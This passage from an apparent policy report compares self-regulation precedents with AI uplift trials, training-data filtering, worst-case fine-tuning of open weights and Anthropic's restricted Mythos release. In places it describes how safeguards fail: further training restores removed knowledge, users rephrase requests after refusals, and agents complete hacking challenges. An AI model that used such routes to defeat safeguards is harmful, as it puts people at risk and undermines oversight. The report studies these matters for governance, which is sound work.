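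Abuse is also harder to detect in AI. Christie and Schultz did not need the NASD's permission to study price quotations, but outside researchers could check a standards body's treatment of unreleased models only if it published the test results.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up. INPO inspects its members' plants and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that membership is voluntary but that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Ho Nieh, chair of the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way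 more intrusive" than the NRC's.

The utilities had strong reasons to accept this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney, who is scornful of the NRC, argues that the utilities created INPO after realising that they were in effect one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho says more cautiously that insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The utilities also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them.

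The country has not had another accident of this kind since. Camacho also cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. INPO's record also has flaws. In 2002, after years of inspections by INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

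The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shares what it learns among its members but keeps its assessments of individual plants from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested. Confidentiality may make operators more open with inspectors. But if AI labs copied this arrangement, universities and start-ups would not learn from the labs' accidents.

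New reactor companies have been slow to join. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to a framework that raised questions for smaller reactors. Nobody has excluded these companies, but INPO is voluntary and cannot require them to join. Meanwhile the NRC, the public regulator behind INPO, plans to inspect plants less often. Nieh has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture, so INPO's success has become an argument for weakening public regulation.

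Other industries have struggled to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The oil industry set up its safety centre inside its lobbying organisation, the American Petroleum Institute. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO, has a subtitle about why the nuclear example cannot be replicated.

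One likely reason is competition. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by telling others about a faulty valve. AI labs compete for the same customers and might win some after a rival's accident. But a serious enough accident could bring restrictions on all of them, and the labs' fear of that is their closest equivalent to the utilities' shared liability.

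### What separated better results from worse

| | Rating agencies | NASD before 1996 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the assessor | The companies it graded | The firms it policed | The utilities it inspected |
| Whether they could choose another | Yes | No | No |
| Public regulator | Recognised the agencies but had no formal way to monitor them | Supervised the NASD but acted years late | Had its own inspectors and binding rules |
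| Who bore the losses | Mostly investors | Mostly investors | The plant's owner, then all reactor owners |
| Result | Serious failures | Dealers protected one another | Good safety record |

Industry funding alone does not explain the failures, because industry also funded INPO. But companies issuing bonds could switch to a more lenient rating agency, while utilities had no alternative to INPO. A single assessor is not under pressure to win business by being lenient, but the NASD had no competitor either and still favoured its most powerful members.

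A public regulator helps more if it can discover failures for itself. The SEC forced the NASD to reform only after outside economists and the press had drawn attention to the problem, whereas the NRC had inspectors at the plants all along.

Shared losses are the clearest difference between INPO and the other two. They give a firm a reason to report careless competitors and to accept being inspected. These three cases cannot establish that shared losses mattered most, because nuclear power also had the strongest regulator and the weakest competition.

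INPO benefits from government oversight and a way to share losses, both of which the body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning may lack. A law could make the labs share losses by requiring every frontier lab to contribute to compensation when one of them causes a disaster. This would give the labs a reason to care about one another's safety, but also a reason to keep out any newcomer they considered risky, including developers of open models. Someone other than the labs would therefore have to control admission.

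### Cryptography

For most of the twentieth century, governments did much of the serious research on codes in secret. In 1976 and 1977, academics in the United States published the first methods of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages and now protects online payments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that such work would make its job harder.

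In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them a university professor's, but lifted both within months after protests. In the early 1980s researchers began sending papers to the NSA for voluntary review. Most of the evidence of harm was classified, so the people affected could not challenge it.

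The government had more success with secrets that outsiders did not know existed. In 1974, researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. In between, designers unaware of the attack produced ciphers vulnerable to it, such as Japan's FEAL. The secrecy helped American intelligence but left some civilian systems weaker.

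Secrecy sometimes delayed public knowledge for much less time. British intelligence staff devised the main public-key cryptography methods between 1970 and 1974, but academics discovered them independently within about four years.

The export restrictions lasted longest. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. The 56-bit keys then common in the United States have 65,536 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computing time to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. Strong encryption had already spread abroad, notably through Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges.

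In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had clearance to see secret evidence, judged that wide use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended loosening US export controls on encryption, and the government largely lifted them in 2000. For compatibility, some software kept the weak encryption settings that the controls had required for export. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many modern browsers and websites to use those settings.

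The encryption case is a good precedent for advocates of open AI, but it has two limits. First, encryption mainly protects its users, unlike a model that can design a weapon. Second, the public cannot measure what the restrictions achieved, because the agencies that benefited do not publish which messages they read. The committee's method may be the more useful precedent for AI, since independent people examined the secret evidence and published their conclusion.

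### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. In December an American biosecurity advisory board that had read the manuscripts recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board thought the possible harm from publishing those details was too great.

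The board could only advise, but the journals delayed publication. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on similar experiments, which ended up lasting a year. The board also wanted the government to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government could not find a workable way to do this. It would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and then stop the recipients from passing the details on.

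In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. The American board reconsidered in March, after the groups revised and clarified their papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June, about six months after the first recommendation.

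One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the NIH had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The NIH had both funded the research and organised the review of its dangers, a conflict of interest that also exists in AI. But the board included people with no stake in the experiments, and its split vote was public. No AI lab has submitted a release decision to a comparable review.

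The delay did not keep the central result secret. Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011, and the dispute made it famous. Two groups had also reached similar results independently, which suggested that others could. By the time a paper exists, several people already know how to repeat the experiment. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, though that is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Scientists remain divided. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, which moved the argument from whether to publish such work to whether to do it at all.

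### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, fake news and impersonation. OpenAI made this decision based on its own judgement of the risks. It gave selected research partners early access, while other researchers had to wait.

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In August, two computer-science graduates from Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Others built comparable models that year. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

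Critics dismissed the delay as publicity. Defenders saw it as practice for more dangerous models, and OpenAI's partners did use the time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. The model's later record suggests the immediate danger was small. Nobody can say how much misuse the delay prevented, because there was no similar period when the full model was freely available.

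Under the disclosure rule, withholding GPT-2 had little benefit once others could train an equivalent for the price of a car. That reasoning does not apply to a model that costs billions to train. In another way, GPT-2 is closer to the present than the other five cases. Its staged release ended in publication, but in 2020 OpenAI withheld the weights of its successor, GPT-3, and sold access through its own servers, a restriction that also suited the company's business.

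| | Cryptography | Bird flu | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Research, patents and strong exported software | Details of two papers | The larger versions of a model |
| For how long | Months for the secrecy orders, decades for export controls | About six months | Nearly nine months |
| Whether others reproduced it | Yes, sometimes after many years | Two groups had similar results from the start | Yes, within six months |
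| Later judgement | Export controls largely abandoned | Still disputed | Danger overestimated; value as practice disputed |

### What cases can and cannot show

A single case can show that an outcome is possible. INPO shows that competitors' inspectors can be stricter than the state's, and the NASD shows that an industry body can use its powers against newcomers even while a public regulator supervises it. A well-documented case can also show how the outcome came about, which is more useful to someone designing an AI standard. For example, the SEC identified the committees through which Nasdaq dealers protected one another, so a new body can keep its members off similar committees.

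Even accurate cases cannot show how often an outcome occurs, so general conclusions drawn from them can be wrong, especially when people choose the cases to win an argument. Gomez cites rating agencies and car dealers, where privileges for private firms worked out badly. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) defends safety rules by citing restaurants, cars and nuclear material, where regulation and a thriving industry coexist. Opponents of secrecy tend to cite cryptography, while its supporters tend to cite pathogens.

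The six cases here are not a representative sample, because they are all famous, and institutions usually become famous by failing or by doing unusually well. To estimate how often self-regulation works, researchers would have to list every supervised industry body, including those in futures trading, electricity and horse racing that Thomas mentions, and judge them all by the same measure. No such list is possible for withheld research, because if a secret was never rediscovered or leaked, there is no public record that withholding it worked or that it harmed people who could have used the research.

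## Experiments on whether AI access adds dangerous ability and whether withholding works

Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, can partly measure how much a particular model would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Past cases of secrecy cannot show this. In other experiments, researchers test a remedy by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data and checking whether the model still lacks that knowledge.

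### Four trials with people

Between December 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported four trials covering biology and hacking. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. The trial's tasks together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked with a harmless virus.

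The other two trials were done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested hacking in a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Trial | Participants | Models | Measure | Result | Uncertainty |
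|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 staff with no laboratory experience | OpenAI's o1 | Finishing the procedure within two attempts | 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without | Far too few people to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Completing three core tasks in eight weeks | 4 of 77 with AI (5.2%), 5 of 76 without (6.6%) | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
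| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy on eight sets of problems | About 17% with AI, 5% without | Odds 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Several, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Completing simulated attacks from start to finish | On the easiest attack, AI added 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users | Mostly not statistically significant |

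In the biology trials, both groups could use the internet.

### Small gains in the laboratory

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group in the Active Site trial would complete the core tasks, but hardly anyone in either group did. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

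The AI group did better on easier measures. In that group, 69% of participants kept human cells alive and growing through three rounds, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, but a modest benefit is the most likely interpretation.

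An increase in laboratory success does not produce an equal increase in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. But funders had little room to influence the result. They advised on the design but had no authority over it, Active Site registered its main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

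The Los Alamos pilot also gives slight evidence that AI helps. Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. But staff helped anyone who got stuck, and most people in both groups eventually finished, so the task could not reveal much uplift from AI.

### Why written tests predict laboratory work badly

AI helped much more when the whole task was on a screen. One test in the study by Zhang and colleagues asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Novices with AI scored 27.7% on it and novices without AI 5.1%, while expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. (The headline figure of 4.16 compares odds. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.)

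Experts write benchmark questions, so the questions contain the right technical terms and relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Participants in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

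Novices also didn't get everything they could out of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model working alone often outscored novices using AI. On one long virology task, AI made no difference. Everyone had received the scientific paper explaining the central method, so the AI group had less to gain. That fits the idea of marginal risk, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models had refused to answer, which may have affected the result.

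*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site trial, argues against the conclusion that the need for hands-on skill protects the public whatever a model knows. It examines a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked.

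On this count, 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded in the lab, not 21%. The true figure for novices in general may be lower, because people who planned well may also have been better at hands-on work. But some failures came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

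A new laboratory trial with current models would test this, and the company Reflection says it has begun such trials. For the launch of Reflection's model Beam, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only a small written exercise, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but the exercise cannot support that conclusion because it had few participants and one extreme result. Comparing two models also cannot show by itself how either compares with a search engine.

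### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The hacking trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants had eight hours, but almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think this help gave them enough grounding and motivation to carry on.

They published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, some of the same researchers reported a different result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

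This retest had no human participants to compare, so it measured what an agent can do rather than uplift. But if the agent does nearly all the work, its user's skill matters much less. The targets were also undefended. Real organisations can notice an intruder and respond, and AI helps defenders too.

It is unclear which attackers gain most. The larger gain for novices in the RAND trial suggests that AI narrows the gap between beginners and others. By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams in a hacking competition gained considerably from AI agents, while weaker teams did worse with them. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. The competition was not a randomised trial, so these teams may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results.

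Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running (METR, 2026). A lab usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it cannot run an eight-week trial for every model. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still predictive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier lab.

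This schedule works only if a lab can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models would have to run the trial before release or rely on a safeguard that still works after publication.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and retraining can remove the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the knowledge in the first place. They work at Oxford, the UK's AISI and EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models.

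The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. They searched the training text for words linked to those subjects. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of the words, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a lighter version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

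O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal amounts of text. They filtered the text for some models and left it unfiltered for others. After training, they gave some of the models a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
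|---|---|---|
| Questions on the removed subject | At the level of guessing in one format, somewhat above it in another | Also low |
| Further training on unrelated text | Stayed ignorant | Knowledge soon returned |
| Further training on the removed subject | Resisted for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Gave way much sooner |
| Answer supplied in a passage at the time of use | Could use it | Mostly could not |
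| General knowledge and reasoning | No clear loss | No clear loss |

Filtering the training data withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best safeguards added afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of further training is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to start such training could probably continue it cheaply. They expect that obtaining suitable text would be harder. The stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

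Filtering's clearest weakness is that a model with a search tool can still find a dangerous passage online and explain it. Circuit breaking helped with this, and models with both protections did best overall, but none of them withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That is less reassuring if the person needs the model's help to understand the passage.

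The finding that filtering did not reduce general ability also has limits. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense and reading, and the models were small, text-only and weaker than other open models of their size. A frontier model that vaccine researchers rely on might lose abilities that these tests don't measure. Filtering also works better on precise facts than on bad behaviour, such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

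Later work suggests that filtering could be more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing medical knowledge by filtering out individual words and fragments rather than whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was about as weak in medicine as if it had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small. The result also shows how much useful knowledge a badly aimed filter could remove.

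Any filter will miss some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes steering what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a set of parameters that the developer can delete. Dangerous documents that nobody had labelled still mostly changed those parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries this on a model that has already been trained, which is harder because the knowledge has already spread through the model. When the method steered only new learning, the model still answered 68.4% of the test questions correctly, so the method also has to move old knowledge. If such techniques withstood attacks, a lab could offer the complete model to vetted users and publish a version without those parameters.

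### Models trained on genes and proteins

Some biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and the evidence on filtering their training data is less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether further training restores the missing ability in Evo 2.

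*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered versions of a protein model with 3 billion parameters, scoring each by how closely its rankings matched laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both versions received the same further training on a mixture of viral and other proteins. This closed part of the gap between them, but the filtered model still scored 0.063 lower on viral proteins (95% interval 0.033 to 0.097). The gap disappeared when the filtered model was first trained on the withheld data.

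Filtering protects a model as long as an attacker lacks the removed data. Collecting and checking explanations of dangerous biology takes expertise, but many viral sequences are in public databases, so the protection is weaker for sequence models.

Keeping a whole tool private could fail in a similar way. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate a biology model from limited public information. AISI expects agents to improve at this. If they do, a developer that publishes a paper but withholds the model might gain less time than it expected.

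### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology.

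OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. That supports the release if models are judged by marginal risk, though the next developer can then use gpt-oss as its own baseline.

OpenAI ran this test on its own model and set the "High" level itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the result, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI was well qualified to play the attacker, because few attackers have its training methods, but it also had a reason to want a reassuring answer. Outsiders can check the result by running their own tests on the published weights, which they could not do with a closed model. However, a test from August 2025 cannot cover techniques invented since, and people can keep applying new ones to the weights indefinitely.

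### What the results do to each side's case

Critics of keeping models closed can fairly cite the Active Site trial. Participants used some of the best models of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off, and still gained little in the laboratory. One of those models was o3, which outperformed OpenAI's specially trained versions of gpt-oss. A ban on open models of that class could not have been justified by proven laboratory uplift for novices. But this argument applies only to that class, and Rodriguez and colleagues give a specific reason to expect more uplift from 2026 models.

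Closed release did not reliably stop people from getting dangerous help either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the AI group showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. In the hacking trial, half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those users had to follow up at least three times, which slowed them down. A lab that wants open models restricted should have to show that its own safeguards work better than these did.

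The hacking retest supports restriction more strongly because it shows an ability that most participants had lacked months earlier. The agents were publicly available closed models, so the labs were the first who could restrict that ability. If open-weight models reach the same level, nobody will be able to withdraw the ability.

Effective filtering would give regulators an option between a ban and unrestricted release. A standard could allow a developer to publish weights if it had filtered the training data and independent testers had tried to restore the removed knowledge. Start-ups and universities could still build on the model, and most would never need that knowledge. Vetted biologists could supply it when they use the model, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

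Under such a standard, somebody would have to decide what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by using an existing set of questions. They also noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Developers could publish their methods without revealing the dangerous text, which would help others make safer open models.

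Filtering probably suits biology, where trials have found the least practical uplift, better than hacking, where agents have improved fastest. A language model can write good software without detailed knowledge of virology, but finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as fixing them.

### Rare, skilled and well-funded attackers

A trial estimates how much AI helps its volunteers on average, but a catastrophe might need only one success. If nobody in a group of 77 people completes a task, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%, and almost 40 out of 1,000 people who made a serious attempt might succeed. In the Active Site trial, five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, which shows that the most capable novices may be very different from the average one. This does not mean that they could have made a weapon, because they had a stocked laboratory and did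 the work in separate pieces.

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that trained people can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on written plans and found that AI clearly helped, although none of the plans looked fully workable. The two laboratory trials included only novices.

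A state or a rich group could hire experts, spend years on a project and pay for the data that a filter had removed. The $200,000 cost that might stop an amateur would not stop such a group. It may also need AI less, because it can already get the knowledge in other ways. None of these experiments measures which effect is larger.

METR thinks researchers should start piloting trials with expert teams now. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something rather than follow an established procedure. A realistic test of whether a team could design a new weapon might produce the design, so researchers would have to stop before the final steps or keep the results secret.

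## What happened when models and findings were restricted and when weights were open

No trial can show what attackers and defenders do once a dangerous model exists. The fullest record of this comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 and gave to selected organisations so they could fix their software first.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

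Hackers usually have to find a flaw in a program and then build an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner did not intend. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could do both better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine.

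Anthropic withheld the model because the company had no safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to have a head start. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave access to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

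Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing. None of the named partners was a university, a hospital or a public body. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. The countries listed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which include Canada, France, India and Japan, are all friendly to the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

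About 200 organisations were then in the programme. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the programme still benefited when Microsoft fixed a flaw in software it used, if somebody installed the update. But the hospital could not use the model to check its own systems.

### What the defenders found and fixed

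The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Fixing flaws was now harder than finding them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so that they had time to write fixes.

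Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gives the running totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

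Nearly seven months after the project began, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That figure understates what the project achieved because it excludes repairs that partners such as Mozilla made with their own access.

Outsiders have criticised the data. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Maintainers had patched another 18 before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the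 project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims.

These criticisms weaken Anthropic's claims about how severe the flaws were and how well it kept its records. They weaken the claim that the flaws were real less, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, although Anthropic hired the firms. The low number of repairs is the bigger problem for the strategy of restricted release. A longer restriction would have produced more discoveries, but the maintainers would still have lacked the time to fix them. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

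### Epoch AI's outside review

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June, and its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached different conclusions about the two hacking skills.

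Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploit building into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Part of the confusion came from testers who had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

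The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But the partners had also received a lot of money for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, found only one minor flaw with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage here was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which saves people time.

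Epoch AI concluded that the danger was not just hype, and that defenders would have to patch much faster if everyone had such a model. Its review supports restricting exploit-building more than restricting the search for flaws. A filter that blocked exploit-building but still let users search for flaws would preserve more of the model's usefulness than withholding it entirely, and Anthropic tried something like this next.

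### How the ability reached the public

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone, with filters to block dangerous requests. Anthropic set the filters to block many harmless requests too, so that anyone who got past them would probably reach only harmless material.

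| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic and about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 with filters; selected partners, through Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customer could use either new model; Mythos Preview stayed available to partners |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 |
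| 1 July | The public regained Fable 5 |
| September | Anyone with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking ability |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's models |

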